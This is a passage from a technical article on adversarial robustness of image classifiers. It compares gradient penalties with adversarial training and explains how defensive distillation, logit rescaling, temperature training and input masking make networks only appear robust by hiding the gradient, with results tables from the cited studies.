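Gradient penalties had previously failed on ImageNet, and Swin-B differs from the earlier networks in several ways, including its activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of the activation function alone in an experiment with ResNet-50. They measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
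|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raises robust accuracy by 23 percentage points when training with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. With GELU, an ordinary convolutional network trained with the penalty comes within 2.6 points of one trained adversarially, so the penalty can work well without a transformer.

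Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks did gain robustness from gradient penalties. The experiment does not contradict this, because it used only one penalty strength, chosen to rival adversarial training. Still, the activation function probably explains part of the poor early results, since raising the penalty on a ReLU network would have made accuracy collapse before the network became as robust as adversarial training would make it.

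### The penalised network among its rivals in 2026

*RobustBench* lists a Swin-B from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' paper. In 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* retested it on 1,000 ImageNet images and found 79.1% clean accuracy and 53.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. These figures are closer to the penalised network's than to the adversarially trained one's. The sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the 53.1% is consistent with the published 51.6%.

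In the same tests, robustness varies widely among networks of similar size. A Swin-B from 2022 scored 38.8% under AutoAttack, and a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) from 2023 scored 53.6% with little more than half as many parameters. Differences in architecture and training recipe can thus change the score by more than the 4.5 points separating the penalty from adversarial training. Only a comparison like Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues', with the same network and nearly the same recipe, is very informative about the penalty itself.

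The penalised network's published figure is about five points above the average for the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard. Adversarially trained models still score highest. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.56% for an adversarially trained Swin-L, the larger version of the same transformer, and models built on similar adversarially trained networks have since joined the leaderboard.

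### Constraining the direction instead of the norm

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got their most puzzling result with a penalty that aligns logit gradients with the edges in the image. Nothing in the penalty's formula limits the size of the gradient, yet a network trained with it reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. That robust accuracy is about 62% of what adversarial training achieved on the same network.

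They had noticed that robust networks react mostly to edges, and ordinary ones to flat areas. In the ordinary Swin-B, the correlation between the logarithms of gradient strength and edge strength at each pixel was −0.45. In the penalised and adversarially trained networks, it was +0.56. After edge alignment, the correlation was +0.61.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness. But to first order, an attacker can raise the loss by the same amount whichever way a gradient of a given norm points, so turning the gradient towards the edges cannot protect the network by itself. More likely, a network that has to respond to edges stops using the faint patterns in flat areas that made its loss so steep, which shrinks its gradient relative to its margin.

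A later test by Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) is less encouraging. In *DeepDefense*, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with an edge-alignment penalty and with penalties that align the loss gradient with the image, and the gradients at the next two layers with the values at those layers. The table shows accuracy under an adaptive version of PGD, which they ran with and without a target class. It includes only images that all the networks classified correctly before the attack.

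| Training | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Edge alignment | 33.8% | 15.4% |
| Alignment in three layers | 57.8% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial | 42.5% | 28.0% |

Lin and colleagues emphasize the untargeted attack, under which alignment in three layers beats adversarial training by 15 points. But robustness should be judged by the stronger, targeted attack, under which alignment loses by almost 9 points. Its accuracy drops from 57.8% to 19.4% when only the attacker's objective changes, which suggests that much of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. They also report 86% accuracy under AutoAttack for the undefended network. That cannot be right, because AutoAttack includes the kind of targeted attack that reduced the same network's accuracy to zero.

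### The cost in clean accuracy

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalty lowered Swin-B's clean accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman's weaker penalty raised clean error by about 2 points, and their stronger one raised it by nearly 5.

Increasing the penalty further improves robustness only slightly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the weight on the gradient norm from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight on the cross-entropy from 0.8 to 0.6. To first order, this increases the size of the attack that the network trains against from 6/255 to about 9/255. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose by 0.9 points to 52.5%, the best result for any weight they tried, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Robust accuracy was still 3.6 points lower than with adversarial training, so a weak penalty does not fully explain the gap.

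When the gradient penalty is extremely strong, the network stops responding to the image. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that networks trained with too strong a penalty tended to have the same accuracy on clean and attacked images. Although equal accuracies normally suggest robustness, a classifier that gives every image the same answer also has them.

The penalty also reduces gradients on clean images that the model misclassifies, which doesn't improve robust accuracy because the answer is already wrong. The penalised Swin-B often has a small gradient on the clean images it misclassifies, while the adversarially trained Swin-B nearly always has a large one.

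Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient at perturbed images. Starting from the adversarially trained network, one more pass through the data with this penalty raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 56.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% to 76.6%. The gain is small, if it is real, and the penalty used this way no longer saves training time.

### Small gradients on training images, large ones on test images

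A penalty acts on the training images, but an attacker perturbs new ones. In the experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the average gradient norm kept falling on training images late in training but rose on test images. The average test cross-entropy started to rise after about 40 passes through the data, even though the test error rate was still falling. Vulnerability tracked the cross-entropy rather than the error rate, so stopping training early worked as a mild defence.

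The gap probably arises because the loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. A network that has nearly memorised its training images gives the wrong classes almost no probability, so the gradient shrinks on those images even if the logits are as steep as before. On a new image where the network is uncertain or confidently wrong, the same steep logits produce a large gradient.

Gradient direction also generalizes poorly from training images to test images. When Lin and colleagues aligned gradients with the image, the average cosine between the two was about 0.94 on training images. On test images it was 0.47 for the network with alignment in one layer and 0.54 for the network with alignment in three layers.

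Adversarial training has a similar weakness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images. Late in adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed versions of these images began to rise just as accuracy on perturbed test images began to drop. The effect grew with the training budget, and removing the hard images improved test robustness. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network can fit such images only by memorising their labels.

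On ImageNet, with over a million training images, the penalty's effect carries over to validation images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average l2 gradient norm on these images of 28.7 for the ordinary Swin-B and 0.31 for the penalised one. The adversarially trained network's average was also 0.31, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 is 4.5 points higher than the penalised network's. The average gradient at clean images therefore cannot explain the difference between them. Their losses differ farther from the clean images, where the penalised network's gradient grows faster along the path of an attack.

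## Gradients made small by rescaling the output

The two Swin transformers had the same average gradient norm but different robustness, and much larger mismatches between gradient norm and robustness are easy to produce. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network gives the same answer to every image, and every perturbation that caused an error before still does. But this rescaling can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss fall to zero.

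### Probability minus label

Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives $L = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - z_y$. The derivative of this with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - q_k$, where the label $q_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

This form of the formula from the start separates two influences on the gradient. The logit gradients $\nabla_x z_k$ measure how strongly the scores depend on the pixels, while the weights $p_k - q_k$ depend only on the probabilities. For the photograph of the cat, the weights are −0.295 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for ship. If the network gave the cat a probability of 0.9999, no weight could exceed 0.0001 in magnitude. The gradient would then be about 3,000 times smaller, even if the logit gradients were unchanged.

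The weights always add up to zero, so the loss gradient's norm is at most

$$(1-p_y)\,\max_{j\neq y}\|\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\|$$

A very confident network therefore has a tiny loss gradient however steep its logits are.

High confidence shrinks the ordinary gradient almost to zero, but it has the opposite effect when an attacker aims for one particular wrong answer. To turn the cat into a dog, the attacker lowers $-\log p_{\text{dog}}$, so the label in the formula is now "dog". At a cat probability of 0.9999, the weights are about 1 for cat and −1 for dog, so the targeted gradient has its full strength.

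### One classifier at four scales

The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs had a margin of 1.5 and weights with an l1 norm of 61.4. Its nearest error is therefore 1.5/61.4 = 0.0244 away in l-infinity distance, or about 6.2/255. The table shows the effect of multiplying its output by $c$. Here we measure the loss gap up to log 2 (about 0.693), the loss at which a two-class classifier changes its answer.

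| $c$ | Loss | Loss gap | l1 norm of the loss gradient | Gap divided by gradient | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.686 | 0.0075 | 0.30 | 0.0245 | 0.0244 |
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.492 | 11.2 | 0.044 | 0.0244 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 3,700 | 0.0244 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | undefined | 0.0244 |

At $c = 0.01$, the gradient is 37 times smaller than at $c = 1$, but the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 0.504. The loss gap has shrunk more than the gradient, by a factor of 66, so the attacker does not need a larger perturbation. Dividing the gap by the gradient gives almost exactly the true distance to the decision boundary.

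At $c = 10$, the loss gap is close to its largest possible value, and the first-order estimate of the distance to the nearest error is 3,700, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The linear approximation fails because the probability of the wrong class grows exponentially as the attacker lowers the margin, and the gradient grows with it. Over the distance of 0.0244, the first-order formula predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.000005, but it rises by 0.69. In the three-quantity condition for a guarantee, the linear-approximation error is now almost as large as the loss gap.

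FGSM still works at $c = 10$, where each entry of the gradient is about 0.00000006 but keeps its sign. At $c = 100$, the exact gradient norm is about $4\times10^{-62}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so FGSM fails. The targeted gradient of the same classifier, however, has a norm of 6,140.

If we use the negative margin as the loss, scaling the output by $c$ gives a margin of $1.5c$ and a gradient norm of $61.4c$, so the ratio of margin to gradient norm is 0.0244 at every scale. The size of the margin's gradient relative to the margin is therefore a more reliable measure of vulnerability than the size of the loss gradient.

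Training can lower a gradient penalty on a correctly classified image by raising the scale $c$, as in the example with one pixel and one weight. Misclassified images discourage this, since their losses and gradients grow with $c$, but a network that fits all its training images has no misclassified ones to counter the effect. Testing a penalised network only with the cross-entropy gradient could therefore be very misleading. AutoAttack, which the penalised Swin-B passed, is a better test because it also uses a loss that does not depend on the scale.

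### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a rescaled output is defensive distillation. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit by $T$ before exponentiating. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives to each training image, also at that temperature.
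3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Distillation appeared to make networks much more robust. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, FGSM fooled an undefended network on 88.03% of images, but fooled a network distilled at a temperature of 100 on less than 1.5%. The success rate of an earlier attack, which changes a few pixels by large amounts, fell from 97% to 0.45%.

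Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the change of temperature in the last step. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The last step lowers the temperature to 1, so the logits are no longer divided, which in effect sets $c$ to about 100. Carlini and Wagner found that the l1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

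Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. They also simplified the rule by which the few-pixel attack chooses its pixels. The attack then made the distilled network give the chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it suggests that distillation helped little, if at all.

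Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaced the cross-entropy with a margin. To get the answer $t$, the attacker minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

together with the size of the perturbation. The number $\kappa$ sets how decisively the network must choose $t$ before the attack stops trying to widen its lead. No softmax appears in the formula, so confidence cannot shrink the gradient. The attack succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The table shows the average size of the perturbations it needed for a randomly chosen wrong answer.

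| Dataset and norm | Undistilled | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its benefit on CIFAR-10, where it nearly doubled the perturbation an attacker needed. But even a targeted attack needed an average perturbation of only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual budget. The improvement is also much smaller than the drop in attack success from 97% to 0.45% would suggest.

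They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. As it rose, the older few-pixel attack failed more often, as they expected from Papernot and McDaniel's work. But the average distance to the adversarial images that the new l2 attack found did not change with temperature (correlation −0.05), so raising the temperature had weakened the older attack without making the network more robust.

In a separate test, nearly all adversarial images made on an undefended network with $\kappa = 40$ also fooled a distilled one. Between two undefended networks, $\kappa = 20$ was enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder.

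Dividing the logits by $T$ restored the few-pixel attack but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner say they do not know why. FGSM is a weak targeted attack anyway. On their undistilled MNIST network, it could get only 42% of images classified as a randomly chosen wrong digit, however large the perturbation.

FGSM left images unchanged on two datasets when Ross and Doshi-Velez ran it on their distilled networks, because the gradients vanished. They also ran a targeted version of FGSM, and the images it produced fooled the other networks. They report that the targeted gradients "explode" while the ordinary ones vanish, as the weights in the formula predict for a very confident network.

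Their distilled networks also had the largest average loss gradient of all the networks they compared, because the gradient was enormous for a few images, though practically zero for most. The enormous gradients probably come from images that the network confidently misclassifies, where nothing offsets the steeper logits that distillation produces. An average gradient norm can therefore hide the near-zero gradients, and a median would hide the enormous ones.

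Finlay and Oberman describe distillation as a case where the loss gap shrinks along with the gradient, but Carlini and Wagner's measurements fit the row for $c = 100$ better. If we measure the cross-entropy at temperature 1, the loss gap stays large, and the error in the linear approximation makes the small gradient meaningless.

### When the gradient rounds to zero

The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic stores at full precision is about $1.2\times10^{-38}$, and the smallest it stores at all is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$. With two classes, the probability of the wrong class falls below these limits at margins of about 87 and 103. Beyond the second margin, the computer rounds the probability to zero, and the whole gradient becomes zero.

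The gradient can become distorted much earlier. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so at a margin of about 17 the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. Its weight, probability minus label, is then zero, while the tiny weights of the wrong classes remain nonzero. The computed gradient still includes the directions that raise the wrong classes' logits, but not the direction that lowers the correct class's logit. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs would follow this distorted gradient just as it would an accurate one.

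Networks can reach such margins without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide from images of 40 by 50 pixels whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, so the networks became extremely confident. The researchers then ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles. For a small residual network trained only on clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. A linear model trained on the same data had no zero gradients.

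They followed the calculation by hand for two similar images. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The ratio of their exponentials is about $3\times10^{-43}$, which is below the range of full precision, and the softmax returned a probability of exactly zero for the wrong class. The other image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a wrong-class probability of about $1.3\times10^{-16}$, and a nonzero gradient.

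Mahmood and colleagues measured accuracy under two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other lowers the difference between the two logits. The table shows the results for the small residual network, trained with and without ambiguous marks.

| Training images | Loss in the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
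| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image entirely, so 100% accuracy at that budget must mean that the attack has failed. In the third row, measured accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows. True robustness cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

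But the network trained on clear bubbles also kept nearly all its accuracy at 16/255 under the better attack, so its vanished gradient was evidence of neither fragility nor robustness. The network trained with ambiguous marks had far fewer zero gradients at the first step and was much easier to fool.

The same effect may appear on a small scale in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' ImageNet results. Their ordinary ResNet-50 kept 0.25% accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. The mean gradient norm was 3,013 over all images but 0.03 over the images on which PGD failed. The network was probably so confident about those few images that PGD had no usable gradient. This is an inference, since they did not repeat PGD on the same images with rescaled logits. A larger margin could also have made the images somewhat harder to attack, though AutoAttack fooled the network on all of them.

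### Losses that do not depend on confidence

An attacker can avoid these problems by using a different loss from the one that trained the network. The simplest choice is the margin, computed from the logits because a margin between probabilities saturates just as the cross-entropy does. Carlini and Wagner compared the two margins on an undefended MNIST network with randomly chosen targets. The attack succeeded on 100% of images with the logit margin and on 44% to 74% with the probability margin, depending on how they kept the pixel values in range.

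Attacks using the cross-entropy also succeeded 100% of the time in that comparison, but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of the cross-entropy was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one. Their attack balances the loss against the size of the perturbation with one fixed constant. A constant large enough to move the image at the start was far too large near the end, so the attack overshot.

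Croce and Hein went a step further and removed the scale altogether. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every logit by $c$ multiplies the top and the bottom equally, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither. For the cat, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, the DLR is −1/3, and it stays −1/3 if the logits become 200, 100 and −100. After the perturbation that moved them to 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0, it is +0.12, and the positive sign marks an error. The ratio needs at least three classes, so for the ballots Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator.

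The other way out is to keep the cross-entropy and correct the scale before each step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ask which scale makes the rounding error smallest relative to the gradient. While the network's answer is still correct, the part of the gradient that matters most is

$$c\,(1-p_y^{(c)})\,\nabla_x(z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_1})$$

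where $p_y^{(c)}$ is the probability of the correct class after multiplying the logits by $c$. The logit gradients do not change with $c$, so the best scale maximises $c\,(1-p_y^{(c)})$. Raising $c$ from a small value increases the product at first, but eventually the second factor falls faster than $c$ grows. For the linear classifier, the best scale is $c = 0.85$, which brings the margin to about 1.28 and the gradient norm to 11.4. The logits change with every step of an attack, so Yu and colleagues recompute the scale each time.

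They ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss against published defences and compared the results with AutoAttack, which takes thousands of steps. These are some of their accuracies for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial training, very large network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
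| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The neural level sets defence loses 39 points when the attack corrects the scale, so half of its apparent robustness came from the scale of its output. For the two networks with ordinary or fast adversarial training, the choice of loss changes the result by about two or three points. The margin and DLR losses are not always stronger than the cross-entropy, perhaps because they use only two or three logits. With MMA training, AutoAttack finds another seven points of errors that no change of loss uncovers, so this network's gradients must hinder PGD in some other way.

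Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the cross-entropy to floating-point error. This explanation is convincing for a 39-point drop but less so for the small ones, because adversarially trained networks are usually not confident enough for rounding to matter much. Rescaling also changes how the gradient weights the different wrong classes, which could account for a two-point gain without any rounding error.

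Rescaling the output can also mislead attackers who don't use gradients. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies a network's logits by a new random number for every query. A black-box attacker who tries small changes and keeps those that lower the margin can no longer tell which ones did. If a change lowers the cat's margin from 1.0 to 0.8 but the network multiplies the logits for the second query by 1.5, the attacker sees the margin rise to 1.2. The scaling doesn't change accuracy, and it improved robustness against one strong attack of this kind by up to 80%.

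The network itself is no more robust than before. Dashtbani and colleagues say that the method does not protect against attackers who use only the predicted label. An attacker who receives the full list of probabilities may still be able to use them. The differences between the logarithms of the probabilities equal the differences between the rescaled logits, and the DLR is a ratio of such differences, so if one random factor multiplies all the logits, it cancels.

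### Temperature, smoothing and squeezing

Training at a high temperature returned as a defence in 2025, without the distillation. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained networks on ordinary labels at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested them at temperature 1. They ran two attacks, PGD with 20 steps and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, both at 8/255. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

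| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

If the network's robust accuracy really were 94.29%, changing one number in the training code would have beaten the best model on the *RobustBench* leaderboard by 19 points. The other attack lowers the accuracy to 37.32%, and even that is probably much too high. This version of the attack was weak, since it left the undefended network with 19.19% accuracy while PGD reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

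The jump between temperatures 10 and 30 also looks more like a numerical threshold than a gradual gain in robustness. If margins grow roughly in proportion to the temperature, a typical margin of 5 becomes 50 at temperature 10 and 150 at temperature 30. A margin of 150 is large enough for 32-bit gradients to become zero. Xuan and colleagues do not report how many gradients were zero, so this explanation is a guess.

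Xuan and colleagues computed the attacks at temperature 1 and argue that this leaves the gradients at their true strength. But defensive distillation enlarged the logits in the same way, by training at a high temperature and testing at 1. Their own explanation is that a high temperature places each image equally far from all the wrong classes, so the untargeted gradient is weak and points towards all of them at once. Under either explanation, the attack lacks a useful direction and the adversarial images still exist. They concede that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks. They count DLR, which they did not run, as a targeted attack because it always aims at the highest-scoring wrong class.

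Label smoothing and logit squeezing limit the scale of the output. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With ten classes and a common setting, the correct class gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. A network that fits these labels exactly has a margin of log 91, or about 4.5, on every training image. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits, which also keeps margins small.

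Shafahi and colleagues asked in 2019 whether label smoothing and logit squeezing could replace adversarial training. Xuan and colleagues point out that the 2019 method also added Gaussian noise to the images, which makes it hard to tell how much the limits on the logits contributed.

If the network fits the smoothed labels exactly, probability minus label is zero for every class, so the gradient of the training loss is zero however steep the logits are. The true distance to an error depends on the size of the margin, 4.5, relative to the margin's gradient, which label smoothing does not directly limit. In the linear classifier, squeezing the logits only makes $c$ smaller. In a deep network, either method might reduce the slopes of the logits by more than it reduces the margins, which would be a real gain in robustness, but a cross-entropy attack alone could not establish it.

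A more recent method, from *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), gives a clearer test because the paper reports both kinds of attack. The method continues training an ordinary trained network with parts of some images hidden. When the network misclassifies an image or its output is very uncertain, the method normalises the pixel values and gradient entries, multiplies each pixel value by its gradient entry, and replaces the pixels that have the largest products with random noise. The network receives whole images at test time. A second version adds a penalty on the variance of the logits, which is a form of logit squeezing, and a term that compares the network's output with its output for a uniform grey image.

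The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under APGD with each loss. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training.

| Network | Training | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | DLR attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Masking | 85.27% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18 | Masking and logit penalty | 87.64% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 74.57% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking | 83.91% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
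| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking and logit penalty | 81.18% | 21.89% | 28.36% |
| ViT-Tiny | Masking | 71.49% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny | Masking and logit penalty | 71.24% | 14.59% | 15.91% |

With masking alone, the two convolutional networks have almost no robustness. An attacker can choose the loss, so only the lower figure in each row counts. Zhang and colleagues interpret the contrast as masking protecting one "channel" of attack and not another. A simpler reading is that masking made the cross-entropy gradient useless to an attacker without increasing the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

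ResNet-18's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack fell from 77.02% to 36.92% in the second version, which added the logit penalty. We would expect this drop if large logits had been weakening the attack. But the second version also added the comparison with the grey image, so the evidence is not conclusive.

Rescaling the logits cannot affect the DLR attack, so it does not explain why accuracy under that attack rose from 1.28% to 43.29%. The penalty may have made ResNet-18 more robust, though by less than 43.29% suggests. The stronger cross-entropy attack shows that its robust accuracy is at most 36.92%. The true figure is lower if the DLR attack succeeds on any images where the cross-entropy attack fails. Ordinary PGD with 20 steps and the same cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 62.71%, so a better search alone lowered it by another 26 points. Zhang and colleagues did not run the full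 AutoAttack, which might find more errors.

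## Gradients that are small at the input and large nearby

Rescaling the logits doesn't change the ratio of the margin to its gradient, so an attack on the margin gets past it. A margin that bends sharply near the image is harder to deal with. Suppose an attacker moves a distance $t$ away from an image in some direction, and the negative margin along the way is

$$\ell(t) = -1 + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.01)$$

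The loss stays at −1 for the first 0.01 and then rises with a slope of 100. It reaches zero at $t = 0.02$, so the network makes an error there, well within a budget of 8/255 (0.031). If the slope were 100 from the start, the error would occur at 0.01, so flattening the loss at the image cuts the gradient there from 100 to zero but moves the error only 0.01 further away.

A single ReLU neuron can produce this shape, and a gradient penalty does not prevent it. At the image, the penalty and its derivative with respect to the weights are both zero, so training does not flatten the steep part. FGSM leaves the image unchanged, as does PGD if it starts at the image. If PGD starts at a random $t$ within the budget, it lands on the slope about one time in three and then finds the error.

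If a network correctly classifies a training photograph of a cat and one of a dog, the margin for "cat" must fall from positive to negative somewhere between them, so no penalty can remove the slope altogether. Penalising the gradient at the two photographs only affects where the margin falls, and the network is robust only if the drop is far from both.

### How curvature limits the benefit of a small gradient

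In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) analyzed how lower curvature of the loss affects robustness. They consider a classifier with two classes, l2 perturbations, and a loss that is approximately quadratic around the image. Let $c$ be the loss gap, $g$ the norm of the input gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, or the largest curvature in any direction.

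A perturbation of length $r$ raises the loss by at most $gr$ through the gradient and $\nu r^2/2$ through the curvature, which here plays the part of $\omega$. It can cause an error only if the two together reach $c$. Solving for $r$ gives a lower bound on the length of the smallest successful perturbation, $r^*$:

$$r^* \ \ge\ \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

The paper's upper bound comes from considering an attacker who moves straight along the direction of largest curvature. Its formula is the same as the lower bound's, except that the component of the gradient in that direction replaces $g$. The table gives the lower bound for a loss gap of 1.

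| Largest curvature | $g = 1$ | $g = 0.1$ | $g$ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.81 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without curvature, cutting the gradient to a tenth makes the required perturbation ten times as long. With a curvature of 50, the same cut raises the bound only from 0.18 to 0.20. As the gradient approaches zero, both bounds approach $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, which the upper bound never exceeds. In the quadratic model with a curvature of 50 and a loss gap of 1, an attacker therefore never needs a perturbation longer than 0.2, however small the gradient is. Gradient size has a large effect only while $g^2$ is large compared with $2\nu c$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues caution that imposing small gradients may give a false sense of robustness.

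The two bounds are equal when the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

### Curvature in trained networks

The exact Hessian at an image can miss the bending that matters. In the opening example, the second derivative at the image is zero, because the loss is flat there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measure how the gradient changes over a finite step $h$ in a direction $z$:

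$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}$$

In the example, a step of 0.02 gives a curvature of 5,000.

They applied this measure to a ResNet-18 before and after adversarial fine-tuning, which here meant 20 further epochs of training on images perturbed by DeepFool. In the ordinary network, the loss curved strongly in a few directions and very little in the rest. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large curvatures. They then attacked both networks at 4/255:

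| Attack | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM misses nearly all of the ordinary network's remaining vulnerability but only four points of the fine-tuned network's. The paper describes the fine-tuned network as more robust but, in a sense, easier to fool, because a simple attack works almost as well on it as a complex one.

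The softmax also adds curvature to the cross-entropy, but that alone would not explain the ordinary network's 38-point gap. In a two-class linear classifier, the loss can curve strongly, but the gradient's signs are the same everywhere, so FGSM still finds the worst perturbation unless the gradient rounds to zero. PGD can do so much better only if the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget.

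### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against a single-step attack such as FGSM can make the loss curve far more than it does in a network trained without attacks. When this happens, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training, while the network continues to resist FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Accuracy under PGD drops on the training images too, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to the images.

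The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with perturbations of up to 8/255 and attacked with 50 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starting points. Some versions of the training started the FGSM step from a random point within that limit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% |
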